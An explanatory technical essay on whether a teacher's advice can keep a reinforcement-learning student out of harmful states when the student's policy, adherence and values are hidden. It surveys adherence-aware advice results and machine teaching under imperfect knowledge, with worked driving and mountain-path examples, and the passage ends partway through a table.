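# Whether a Teacher's Advice Can Keep a Student out of Harmful States When the Student's Policy Is Hidden

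## What it means to advise a student whose policy is hidden

In action advising, a teacher watches a student carry out a task and suggests, at some steps, what to do next. Either may be a person or a computer program. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs learn tasks by trial and error from numerical rewards.

The problem becomes hard when the teacher can see what the student does but not the policy behind it. A driving instructor in a car without dual controls is in this position. She can see the road and the learner's hands, and she can speak, but she cannot brake or see what the learner intends to do at the next junction, where some mistakes cannot be undone. Her advice may make such a mistake less likely, or more likely if she has misjudged the learner.

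### States, actions and Q-values

A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. For the car, that means its position and speed, the other traffic, and the lights. An action is something the student can do in that state, such as braking or turning left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At a red light, an experienced driver's policy gives braking a probability close to 1, while a beginner's may give a small probability to pressing the wrong pedal.

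A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state, which states how good the immediate result is for the agent. The return is the total of these rewards from some moment onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity that matters most for advice is the Q-value: the expected return of taking one action now and following a given policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write it for a policy π as

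$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

where s is the present state, a the action, R(s,a) the immediate reward, and V^π(s′) the expected return of an agent that starts from the next state s′ and follows π. The sum runs over every state that may come next, each weighted by its probability.

A Q-value therefore depends on both the action and the policy followed afterwards. Suppose the learner is behind a tractor on a country road and the instructor sees a gap in the oncoming traffic. Staying behind the tractor is worth 0, getting safely past it is worth 10, and a head-on collision is worth −1,000. A driver who pulls out and accelerates firmly, as the instructor would, crashes once in 1,000 attempts. For that driver, overtaking has a Q-value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. The learner tends to lose his nerve halfway and ease off the accelerator.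 If he crashes once in 20 attempts, overtaking from the same position has a Q-value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5.

An instructor who goes by her own experience will tell him to overtake. Similarly, computer teachers usually advise the action with the highest value in whatever Q-function they use, according to *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). If those values are for an agent who drives well afterwards, the advice is sound for such an agent but may not be for any other.

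The collision is a harmful state, meaning one whose damage is large and permanent. The probability of ending in such a state can be expressed as a return. If the agent receives a reward of −1 on entering a harmful state, the task ends there, and every other step gives 0 with no discounting, then the expected return equals minus the probability of harm. Theorems about returns can therefore apply to safety, provided that the reward function counts the right things as harm.

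### Advice, override and warning

Advice, in the strict sense, is a suggestion that the student may reject. What the student does when it does not follow advice is its baseline policy, and the probability that it follows the advice at a given step is its adherence level, written θ. The student's actual behaviour, its effective policy, is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(a \mid s) = \theta\, \pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$$

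Suppose the instructor calls out "brake". The learner follows her advice with probability 0.7, and when he doesn't, he still brakes with probability 0.4. He therefore brakes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The instructor sees him brake 82 times in 100 and may overestimate how often he listens, because in 12 of those cases he ignored her and braked by his own choice.

Much of the computing literature fixes θ at 1. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* and *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (2023) both assume that the student always follows advice. An exception is *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which the teacher gives reasons for the action it advises, and a student may reject unhelpful advice from a teacher that trained in a different environment. Assuming full obedience is convenient when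 the student is a program the experimenter has written, but it describes a learner driver poorly.

An override, such as a driving instructor's use of dual controls, blocks or replaces the student's action whether or not the student is willing. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated grid that contains lava pits, where the human's program intercepts any step into the lava before it takes effect. Overriding requires more of the teacher than advising does, because the teacher must have access to the controls and react fast enough to use them. Amir, Kamar and colleagues, in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, note that when a person helps an autonomous car to improve, taking control of the car takes effort beyond that of watching it. When the teacher is wrong, an override puts the error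 into effect, whereas a student who can refuse advice may catch it.

Suggestions also differ in whether they name an action, such as "Turn left", or a state to avoid, such as "Do not go down that street", which leaves the route to the student. Najar and Chetouani's survey found that earlier authors used the word "advice" for both preferences among actions and preferences among states. To follow a suggested action, the student needs only to share the teacher's list of possible actions, but the suggestion's value depends on what the student does next. A warning's value depends less on the student's later actions, so "Do not be alongside the tractor at the bend" is good advice for both bold and timid drivers. However, the student must be able to recognise the state and foresee which actions lead to it. A learner who cannot yet judge distances may agree with the warning and still end up alongside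 the tractor at the bend.

### Four things the teacher may not know

The first thing the teacher doesn't know is the student's present policy. The teacher can learn some of it by watching, because each action is evidence about the rule that produced it. But the teacher has the least evidence about dangerous states, where it matters most, because a student who is kept out of danger never shows how it would behave there. For example, ten hours of quiet driving in town reveal almost nothing about what a learner will do when the car begins to slide on ice.

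Two students with the same current habits may still learn differently from the same advice. One may generalise from it, while the other applies it only at that junction. Programs also differ in how they learn. Torrey and Taylor (2013) observe in *Teaching on a Budget* that a program that initially overrates untried actions will explore them before it repeats an advised one, so advice takes hold more slowly. A teacher who does not know this may mistake the delay for a refusal to follow the advice.

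The third gap between teacher and student is in what they perceive. A driving instructor may see a cyclist in the mirror when the learner has not looked. When the teacher and student are programs, they may represent their surroundings differently. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, allow for a teacher that perceives states differently from the student and advises the action it considers correct. Two situations that call for different advice may look identical to the student, which will then apply the advice for one to the other.

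Finally, the teacher may not know what the student values, that is, the student's reward function. A learner driver who stays well below the speed limit may be frightened, saving fuel, or carrying a cake on the back seat, and the right advice differs in each case. Most of the teacher-student literature does not address this uncertainty, because teacher and student learn one task with one reward function. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* partly relaxes this assumption. Its teacher has learned a different task from the student's, so a good action in one task may be bad in the other, and the paper counts advice as beneficial only where it brings more reward than the student's own choice would have.

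To give advice, a teacher must fill these gaps with assumptions, which make up its student model. If the model is only uncertain, the true student is among the possibilities the teacher considers, and more observation may narrow them down. A misspecified model is a worse problem because none of its possible settings matches the true student. Torrey and Taylor note that, in their own work, the set of policies from which the teacher draws its predictions may not contain the student's policy when the student represents states differently from the teacher.

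### Harm by whose standard

Whether a state is harmful depends on whose standard is used. Suppose a driving instructor teaches a learner to brake in a straight line and never swerve, and a dog runs into the road. For the instructor, the harmful state is hitting a tree, and her rule guards against it. But if the dog is the learner's own, he may think losing it would be the greater and more lasting damage, and by his standard her advice may lead straight to the harmful state.

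When the teacher's standard determines which states count as harmful, the teacher knows which states to steer the student away from. Not knowing the student's values still causes some problems, because it makes the student's next action and willingness to follow advice harder to predict. But if harm is defined by the student's standard, the teacher no longer knows which states to avoid. A teacher who understands the environment, predicts the student's every action and has the student's full trust may still guide the student into the outcome the student most wanted to avoid. The more reliably the student follows advice, the worse this problem becomes. Ignorance of the student's values is then a safety problem in its own right, and better knowledge of the student's habits does not by itself solve it.

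Neither Torrey and Taylor nor Abel and colleagues draw this distinction. They did not need to, because a single reward function defines success for everyone in their settings.

### Where the setting came from

The idea of a program that takes advice is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani trace it to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959, and to a framework from the early 1980s in which a program receives advice, converts it into a usable form and finally evaluates the advice.

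Researchers were working on teaching reinforcement learners by 1992, when Clouse and Utgoff published *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) made the student an apprentice who asks for help. According to Amir and colleagues, the apprentice asks when its Q-values for the available actions are close together, which it takes as a sign that it does not know what to do. The teacher therefore doesn't have to watch constantly, but Amir and colleagues point out that a beginner's estimates are noisy, so it is a poor judge of when it needs help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work. It studies a learner that can consult a mentor, meaning a teacher who answers only when asked, in a world where the learner cannot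 recover from some errors.

In other early systems, the adviser watched and offered advice unasked, but this required access to the student's internals. Maclin and Shavlik, in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, inserted the adviser's suggestions into the learner's utility function, its internal record of what is worth doing. An adviser cannot do this to a person, and often cannot do it to another program. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) points out that a teacher's knowledge may be inaccessible, or incompatible with the way the student stores its own, while a suggested action works whether the agent runs on a neural network or hand-written rules.

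Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, imagined an experienced factory robot instructing a new one from another manufacturer, with neither knowing the other's internal workings. Their rule for when to give advice nevertheless relied on internal information about the student, a count of how often it had updated its estimates for a state. A year later, in *Teaching on a Budget*, they removed this access. The teacher sees each state and action and can give only a fixed number of suggestions, but it "cannot observe or change anything internal to the student". They chose this restriction because they wanted methods that might one day suit human students, such as players being taught by a computer game. They limited the number of suggestions because people have limited patience. Their experiments used only programs as students, and they left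 human students to future work.

Abel and colleagues adopted a similar restriction, but with a human as the teacher and a program as the student. Many existing methods of human guidance were designed for one learning algorithm and had to be re-engineered for another. They wanted guidance that would work for any learner, so they treated the student as a black box. They acknowledged that a human who does not know the student's prior knowledge, way of exploring, representation or learning method cannot give it the most informative advice. However, their teacher can do more than advise, because a program between the student and the world can alter the student's actions and the states and rewards it receives.

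The usual aim in all this work was faster learning, which is different from safety. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* cites a guarantee that advice leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as the advice eventually stops. This guarantee covers the policy the student can eventually learn, but it doesn't rule out collisions during learning.

Judging safety requires formal results on other questions. If the student follows only some of the advice, can a suggestion that would be right for an obedient student make harm more likely? How much does the damage grow when the teacher misjudges how the student learns or what it sees? If the teacher is wrong about what the student values, does watching the student longer correct the error or make the teacher more confident in it? When advice alone cannot keep the student out of harmful states, what else must the teacher know or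 be able to do?

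## Formal results: when the student follows only part of the advice

Advice that is right for an obedient student can make harm more likely for a student who follows only some of it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a teacher advises a student by radio as he walks to a village. The long road has a reward of 6. A mountain path leads to a pass, where a left turn takes him down to the village for a reward of 10 and a right turn takes him over a cliff for a reward of −100. Without advice, he would take the long road, but if he reached the pass, he would turn right.

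If he obeyed every instruction, the best advice would be "take the mountain path, then turn left". Suppose instead that he follows each suggestion with probability 0.9. One time in ten he ignores the first suggestion, takes the long road and receives 6. Otherwise he reaches the pass, where he turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. His expected return is

$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100) = -0.3$$

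Without advice, the student would have received 6 and faced no risk of harm. He comes to harm only if he follows the first suggestion and ignores the second, which happens with probability θ(1 − θ).

| Adherence level θ | Expected return | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no advice) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −13.6 | 19% |
| 0.5 | −19.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −11.6 | 19% |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 1% |
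| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The chance of harm peaks at θ = 0.5, so a student who starts following more of the advice may become less safe. If he follows half of the suggestions instead of a fifth, the chance of harm rises from 16% to 25%.

The advice raises the expected return only if the pass is worth more to this student than the road, that is, if 10θ − 100(1 − θ) > 6, which requires θ above 0.964. If the penalty for the wrong turn is H instead of 100, the threshold is (H + 6)/(H + 10), which is 0.996 for H = 1,000. Even above the threshold, the advice isn't safe. At θ = 0.97 it raises the expected return from 6 to about 6.7, but also gives the student a 2.9% chance of a fall that he wouldn't face without the advice.

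### Why the teacher's own Q-values mislead

The usual computer teacher chooses its advice using its own Q-values, so it would send this student up the mountain. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that those values are correct only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy. Reaching the pass is worth 10 for a teacher who always turns left, but −1 for the student with θ = 0.9.

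The error can occur even when students obey. In that paper the students follow every suggestion, but the teacher can make only a limited number, and between suggestions the students act on their own policies. A teacher on the mountain who could make only one suggestion would face the same problem. If she used it to say "take the mountain path", even an obedient student would reach the pass with nobody to tell him which way to turn. The paper's example is a person playing the arcade game Pac-Man, who tends to think only of surviving the next few moments. A far-sighted program may advise a move that helps only if a long sequence of good moves follows, and the player then doesn't make those moves.

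The paper tested this with six teacher programs that differed in how heavily they discounted later rewards. Each advised five kinds of student on every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. The teacher that played worst on its own averaged 2,493 points, against 3,634 for the best, but it improved every kind of student and was nearly the most helpful teacher. Some students scored lower with advice than without it, including one that had the same discount factor as its teacher.

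One proposal is to choose teachers whose advice is good on average, whatever the student does next, with steadiness of score as a possible sign of this. The evidence for steadiness is modest. Across 30 teachers trained in the same way, the correlation between variability of score and the student's results was −0.3. This method only helps to choose among existing teachers and doesn't give the best advice for a particular student.

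### The adherence-aware decision process

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, showed how to compute that advice when the teacher knows the student's baseline policy and adherence level. They look for the advice that gives the student's effective policy the highest expected return. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π from the start of the task, the problem is

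$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\; J\big(\theta\,\pi_{\text{adv}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

This looks difficult, because the teacher might do better by varying her advice at random or by making it depend on everything that has happened so far. Their solution is to treat the student as part of the teacher's environment. "Advise action a" becomes the teacher's action, and its consequences are a mixture of what follows if the student complies and what follows if he doesn't. The probability of each next state s′ and the immediate reward become

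$$\Pr{}'(s'\mid s,a) = \theta \Pr(s'\mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid s)\Pr(s'\mid s,b)$$

$$R'(s,a) = \theta R(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid s)R(s,b)$$

where b runs over the actions that the student might take on his own. The result is an ordinary decision process with new probabilities and rewards. Standard theory shows that every such process with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that is stationary (the same at all times) and deterministic (one action for each state). The present state already contains everything that affects the future, and tossing a coin between two suggestions can't do better than always making the better one. A teacher therefore loses nothing by using a fixed table with one suggestion per state.

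The value of each state under the best advice satisfies

$$V(s) = \theta \max_a Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)$$

where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward of a plus the discounted value V of the state that follows. A computer can solve this by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly, since each round shrinks the error by at least the factor γ.

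In the mountain example, the teacher can find the best advice by working backwards. At the pass, the best suggestion is "left", and the value of being there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. At the start, the teacher compares −1 for the mountain with 6 for the road, and advises the road. She still advises the action with the highest Q-value, but these Q-values account for the student's future lapses.

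At any single step, the adherence level θ in the equation multiplies the value of every possible suggestion equally, so it can't change which is best. It changes the advice only through the value of later states. If actions don't affect later states, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, partial adherence lowers the return, but the teacher should still recommend the best decision.

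In longer tasks, the best advice changes only at certain thresholds of θ, which depend on what the student does when he ignores the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's medical example has five levels of illness, a state of death and three drug doses. For a fully obedient decision-maker, the best policy is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. That policy remains the best advice only for θ of at least 0.82 if the decision-maker's habit is always to give the low dose, but the threshold falls to 0.20 if the habit is always to give the high dose, because lapses then do much less damage.

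All this assumes that lapses are independent from one step to the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the same advice is best in the worst case where an opponent sets the student's adherence anywhere between θ and 1. But if the student decides once, at the outset, whether to follow all of the advice or none of it, the ordinary best policy is always the best advice. Such a student either walks the mountain path correctly or stays on the road, so with a 90% chance of following, he has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 and no chance of harm. Two students who each follow 90% of suggestions may therefore need opposite advice, depending on whether their lapses are independent or all-or-nothing.

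### How much damage ordinary advice can do

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's main negative result is that advice can do arbitrarily large harm when the teacher ignores partial adherence. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any number M, there is a decision problem in which recommending the policy that would be best if fully followed leaves the student at least M worse off than giving no advice.

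The proof uses an example with five states. The student's baseline policy leads through a state with reward 0 to one with reward 1 at every later step. The teacher's policy reaches the same destination through a different state, which has a reward of 0.1. But if the student follows his own habit in that state, he enters a trap with reward −1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline return is about 98. Following the advice perfectly would raise the return by 0.1, but at θ = 0.9 the same advice lowers it by about 17.6.

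The proof makes the loss arbitrarily large by moving the discount factor towards 1, so that the trap's harm accumulates over an ever longer future. The loss in this example approaches a fraction 2θ(1 − θ) of the baseline return, which is about 2% for a student who ignores one suggestion in 100. This fraction has no such limit in the mountain example, because H can be any size. The theorem therefore rules out any universal safe level of adherence below 1, but it doesn't show that large losses are common. In the paper's two numerical studies, ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by at most 13.3% of the best achievable return in a machine-repair problem and 6.5% in the medical one.

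Lapses can also help. In a variant of the five-state example, the student's habit leads from the intermediate state to a better state than the teacher's destination. A student who follows the advice only some of the time may then do better than one who always follows it or never does. This can't happen if either the teacher's policy or the student's own is already the best possible.

### What the guarantee of improvement requires

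Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when the teacher takes adherence into account, the best advice never gives a lower return than the baseline. This is because the teacher can always recommend the baseline, and the student then does the same thing whether or not he listens. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the return from the best advice never falls as θ rises. This is because the teacher can make a more obedient student behave like a less obedient one by recommending the baseline some of the time.

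Both arguments require the teacher to know the baseline in every state, including those the student never visits. On the mountain, she must know which way the student would turn at a pass where he has never been. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that in their example, such a state could be a newly introduced treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. Past records would then contain little or nothing about what the doctor does in that state. The baseline must also stay fixed. If advice changes what the student does when he ignores it, the guarantee no longer applies.

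This guarantee also does not ensure safety, because it covers only expected return. The student with θ = 0.97 had both a higher return and a higher chance of harm. If the teacher's reward function counts only harm, without discounting, her best advice never raises the probability of harm above its baseline. On the mountain, such a teacher would advise the road at every θ below 1, giving up the extra 4 points that the path offers.

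The paper relaxes the need for exact knowledge in two ways. If the teacher knows only that θ lies in some range, she should compute the best advice for the lowest value in it. A more obedient student will then do at least as well as she planned for. She therefore needs only a reliable lower limit, which is easier to obtain than an exact estimate. The lowest value is the worst case for advice designed for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet remark that it is the worst case for all policies, but their five-state example contradicts this. In that example, the advice "mountain, then left" does worst when θ is about 0.48, and a student who never listens is perfectly safe.

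The other extension covers a partly unknown baseline. The teacher lists the baseline policies that she considers possible and chooses the advice whose worst-case return across that list is highest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a computer can find this advice efficiently if the possibilities in each state are independent of those in every other state. The advice protects against the worst baseline on the list but does not guarantee an improvement over giving no advice. Suppose that a student, unknown to the teacher, would take the mountain path and turn left without advice, earning 10. A teacher who allows for every possible baseline would advise the road, and at θ = 0.9 his expected return would fall from 10 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4, even though he was never in danger.

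### Two students who look the same

Watching the student for longer doesn't always reveal the baseline in unvisited states. Suppose there are two kinds of student. A right-turner is the student described so far. A left-turner would turn left at the pass, but when alone he also takes the long road. However many times the teacher watches a student walk to the village alone, both kinds produce the same record with the same probability, so the record can't change her estimate of which kind she is advising.

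At θ = 0.9, the advice "mountain, then left" gives a left-turner an expected return of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, because he turns left at the pass whether or not he follows the advice there. It gives a right-turner −0.3. If the teacher thinks the student is a right-turner with probability p, the advice has an expected return of 9.6 − 9.9p. This exceeds 6 when p is below about 36%, so a teacher who maximises expected return will then send him up the mountain. More generally, p must be below 4/((1 − θ)(H + 10)), where −H is the return from the fall. At θ = 0.9, raising H from 100 to 1,000 lowers this limit to about 4%.

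If 35% of 1,000 students are right-turners, the teacher's advice raises the average return from 6 to about 6.1, but about 32 students go over the cliff who would not have done so without it. However small p is, a teacher who must rule out harm can recommend the mountain only if she can exclude right-turners altogether or be certain that students will follow her advice at the pass. Otherwise she must withhold a good route from every left-turner, and watching the students for longer would not change this.

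The teacher could experiment instead of watching, but she can't get strong evidence that the student is a left-turner without a test that would probably kill a right-turner. If she sent the student to the pass without advice, a single visit would show which type he is, but a right-turner would die. She could instead advise him to turn left and see whether he ever disobeys. If she begins with even odds, each safe passage makes a right-turner slightly less likely, and after 44 safe passages she can be 99% sure that she has a left-turner. But a right-turner would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving all 44. The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because her evidence is that the student survived a test that a right-turner probably wouldn't have.

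The teacher can experiment safely if the same habit also appears somewhere harmless. She might find a similar fork in a meadow, or ask the student which way he would turn. Both can be sensible, but both assume that what he does in the meadow, or says he would do, matches what he would do at the pass. The adherence-aware process doesn't support this assumption, since a baseline there may prescribe any action in any state. The efficient method for partly unknown baselines even rules it out, because it treats the possibilities in each state as independent. The assumption has to come from the teacher's model of the student, and if that model is wrong, success in the meadow will give her false confidence about the pass.

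Another reply is to replace instructions with warnings. "Do not turn right at the pass" has the same effect as "turn left", since there are only two ways to go, and a student who ignores one suggestion in ten may also ignore one warning in ten. "Stay off the mountain" is safe for both kinds of student, but it produces the same journey as saying nothing. Warnings help a student who is already in danger. If a right-turner has reached the pass without being told to go there, telling him not to turn right cuts his chance of a fall from 100% to 10%. The dangerous suggestion in this example is the one that sends him up the mountain, so a teacher can safely prepare good advice for the pass if she never recommends the route to it.

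The most dependable approach is to give only advice that keeps the student where the teacher has seen him cope. She must check both the places the advice is meant to lead him and those he may reach by ignoring it. Here this means advising the long road, which lowers a left-turner's return by 3.6 points on every journey. Even where she has seen him cope, her evidence is only statistical. If a different student regularly walked over the pass alone, and she had seen him turn left 100 times out of 100, his chance of turning right could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is more than enough evidence for a teacher who maximises expected return, but not for one who must rule out harm. Blocking the right turn would end the dilemma, but the teacher would then be overriding the student instead of advising him.

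### Learning adherence and staying silent

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) study a teacher who has to learn how often the student complies. They also let the teacher say nothing, which they call "defer". In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a teacher can achieve the same effect by recommending the baseline, but only if she knows what it is. Deferring lets even a teacher who knows nothing about the student leave him to act as he otherwise would.

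Adherence is defined slightly differently here. It can vary with the state and the suggestion, and a student who rejects a suggestion always does something else. The learner driver who brakes on 82 out of 100 calls of "brake" therefore has an adherence level θ of 0.82, even though he would have braked anyway on some of those occasions. This makes θ easy to observe. In the other model, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note, nobody can tell whether a student is following advice when his own habit would have led to the same action. Oddly, advice under the new definition can make the suggested action less likely. If a driver brakes 95 times in 100 unprompted but only 90 times in 100 when told to, the teacher should keep quiet.

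Chen and colleagues prove guarantees for two situations. In one, the teacher knows the environment and the student's baseline but not θ. Their algorithm begins by assuming perfect adherence, gives the advice that would be best in that case, and lowers its estimate as refusals accumulate. With high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best possible by more than a chosen margin ε is at most of the order of

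$$\frac{T^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where an episode is one complete attempt at the task, T is the number of steps in it, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. In the other situation, the teacher knows nothing about the environment or the student in advance. A different algorithm first explores by trying out advice and then computes near-optimal advice, after a number of episodes that grows with the fifth power of T.

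These guarantees concern total reward and the number of episodes needed to learn, but they don't limit harm during learning. If the first algorithm advised the right-turner on the mountain, it would start from θ = 1 and send him to the pass. It could detect that his adherence was too low only after refusals there, and he falls each time he refuses. Refusals elsewhere wouldn't help, because θ may differ between states. Counting episodes also assumes that there will be another episode. For a person who can die, the result makes sense only if the teacher advises a series of people with the same baseline and adherence level, and the earlier ones are harmed while she learns.

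Chen and colleagues also discourage unnecessary advice by subtracting a penalty β for each suggestion. They prove that the resulting policy gives advice only where advising now and acting optimally afterwards is worth at least β more than giving no more advice for the rest of the episode. The teacher may instead limit the average number of suggestions per episode, and the second algorithm comes close to the best result for any such limit.

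They tested this on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a simulated student steers a bird past walls to collect stars. When the student was greedy for stars, the teacher gave almost no advice in the opening stretch, which had many stars and few walls, and began advising once walls appeared. When the student was cautious, the teacher gave little advice among the walls. The teacher had found each student's weak points, but it measured them by expected reward. In the mountain example, a right-turner with θ = 0.99 gains about 2.9 from the advice. With β = 1, the penalties for the two suggestions total about 2, so the teacher would still give them despite the 1% chance of a fall.

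Silence has another advantage when the student knows something that the teacher doesn't. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One of two treatments is right for each patient, with equal probability, and the clinician can tell which but the adviser can't. Imposing a fixed treatment would be right half the time, while a recommendation that leaves the choice to the clinician is right every time. Similarly, if the safe turning at the pass depended on the weather, which only the student could see, "use your own judgement" would be better advice than "left".

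The same example shows why it is hard to learn from such cases. The clinician's private information affects both which treatment the patient gets and which one works, so records of recommendations and results may not show what either treatment would do if it were given to everyone. Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, deals with part of this problem. When recommendations have changed behaviour too little for a stable estimate of the treatments' effects, it reports a wide range of possibilities instead of a single figure.

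A teacher's silence and its choice of when to speak may both change how people receive its advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) examines systems that learn when to show people a machine's advice, and its results suggest that these systems may help less when people follow the advice less. It concludes that designers must consider both which information is valuable and how people react to information they didn't ask for.

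### When adherence changes

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the single known θ with something closer to human behaviour. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) keeps θ constant but estimates it while learning what to advise. The system suggests lane changes to a simulated driver on a 300-metre stretch of four-lane road. It estimates θ as the share of suggestions the driver has followed, and uses this estimate to weight the values of the advised and baseline actions. In the experiment, the true θ was 0.5 and learning stabilised over 3,000 episodes. The method assumes that the driver's baseline is known and that the driver and the system have the same goal. Simply counting actions that match the advice would also overestimate θ, as in the driving instructor example.

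A single probability of compliance also implies that the student either follows the advice exactly or does what he would have done alone. A driver who hears "slow down a lot" may slow down only a little, which is neither. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving each recommendation in each situation its own probability distribution over the person's possible actions. This model is more realistic, but the teacher must estimate many more probabilities.

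In other models, adherence depends on what has already happened. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), following a recommendation takes effort, which temporarily makes the patient less likely to follow the next one. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) makes adherence depend on the patient's current engagement. While making recommendations, the system must learn how engagement changes, and it can also recommend nothing. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), the probability that a worker follows a suggestion such as "seek shade for 10 minutes" equals the worker's current level of trust. The system makes a suggestion only if it detects a large enough decline in the worker's health.

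Such changes can reverse the right advice. Suppose that the right-turner begins with an adherence level of 0.98, and that following one suggestion tires him enough to lower it to 0.95. A teacher who takes 0.98 as fixed will recommend the mountain, because 0.98 is above the threshold of 0.964. But following that suggestion makes him less likely to follow the next one, which would keep him from the cliff at the pass. Being at the pass is then worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than the road is worth.

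Grand-Clément and Pauphilet deliberately left such rules out of their model. People reject advice for many reasons, including distrust of machines, better information and different aims, and a rule based on one reason may be wrong for a student who has a different reason. A teacher can correct the mistake in the last example by adding a theory of how adherence changes, but only if the theory is right for that student.

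## Formal results: when the teacher misjudges how the student learns or perceives

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's guarantee holds only if the student's baseline policy stays fixed. Teachers usually want to change that policy, so that the student acts well once the advice stops. To do this, a teacher must predict what the student will learn from her advice.

Machine teaching is the branch of computer science that studies how to choose examples so that a student reaches a target, usually with as few examples as possible. Suppose that a learner driver must decide whether a gap in the traffic is long enough to pull out, and that gaps of six seconds or more are safe. If the instructor knows that he is looking for a cutoff in seconds, she needs only two examples: a gap just under six seconds labelled "wait" and one just over labelled "go". *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues,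 2019) uses cutoffs of this kind to show the method's appeal and its weakness, which is that the teacher must know what kind of rule the student is considering. If the learner judges gaps in metres, and both examples involved cars at 30 miles per hour, he may conclude that 80 metres is enough, even though a car at 60 miles per hour covers that distance in three seconds.

Standard theory assumes that the teacher also knows what the student believes at the start, how fast he learns and how he represents each example. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) call this assumption unrealistic for human students and study what happens when the teacher is wrong about each of these things.

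Here the teacher and student agree on what counts as harm, such as a serious collision. Most of the results concern average error, the share of cases in which the student decides wrongly. A driver who misjudges one gap in 1,000 has an average error of 0.1%, whether he waits needlessly or pulls out in front of a lorry.

### Starting beliefs and learning speed

The student in Devidze and colleagues' model considers a finite list of rules and gives each one a score. Whenever the teacher shows him an example, he multiplies the score of every rule that gets it wrong by 1 − η, where η is his learning rate. After a set of examples S, the score of a rule h is

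$$Q(h \mid S) = Q_0(h)\,(1-\eta)^{m(h,S)}$$

where Q₀(h) is its starting score and m(h,S) is the number of examples in S that it gets wrong. When the student has to decide a case, he picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. A student with η = 1 drops a rule after one counterexample, while a student with a small η gives it up slowly. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that, by her own calculation, brings his average error down to a target ε.

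Suppose that she misjudges only the starting scores, and that each of her estimates lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true score. Devidze and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the damage:

$$\text{average error} \le \varepsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

With a target of 5% and both errors equal to 0.2, the student's average error is at most 7.5%. The increase is small because each example multiplies the true and estimated scores by the same factors, so the relative error in the estimates doesn't grow as the teacher gives more examples. But the theorem doesn't cover a misspecified model. If the student believes a rule to which the teacher gives no weight, δ₁ is at least 1 and the formula gives no upper bound.

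Misjudging the learning rate is much worse. By Theorem 2, for any target and any size of error, there are cases in which a teacher who overestimates η leaves the student wrong at least half the time. The proof uses a student with two rules, one always right and one always wrong. For example, suppose the true learning rate is 0.5, the teacher believes it is 0.75, and the student starts with odds of 51.2 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. Each example halves those odds, but the teacher thinks it divides them by four.

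| Examples given | Error, by the teacher's estimate | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 93% | 96% |
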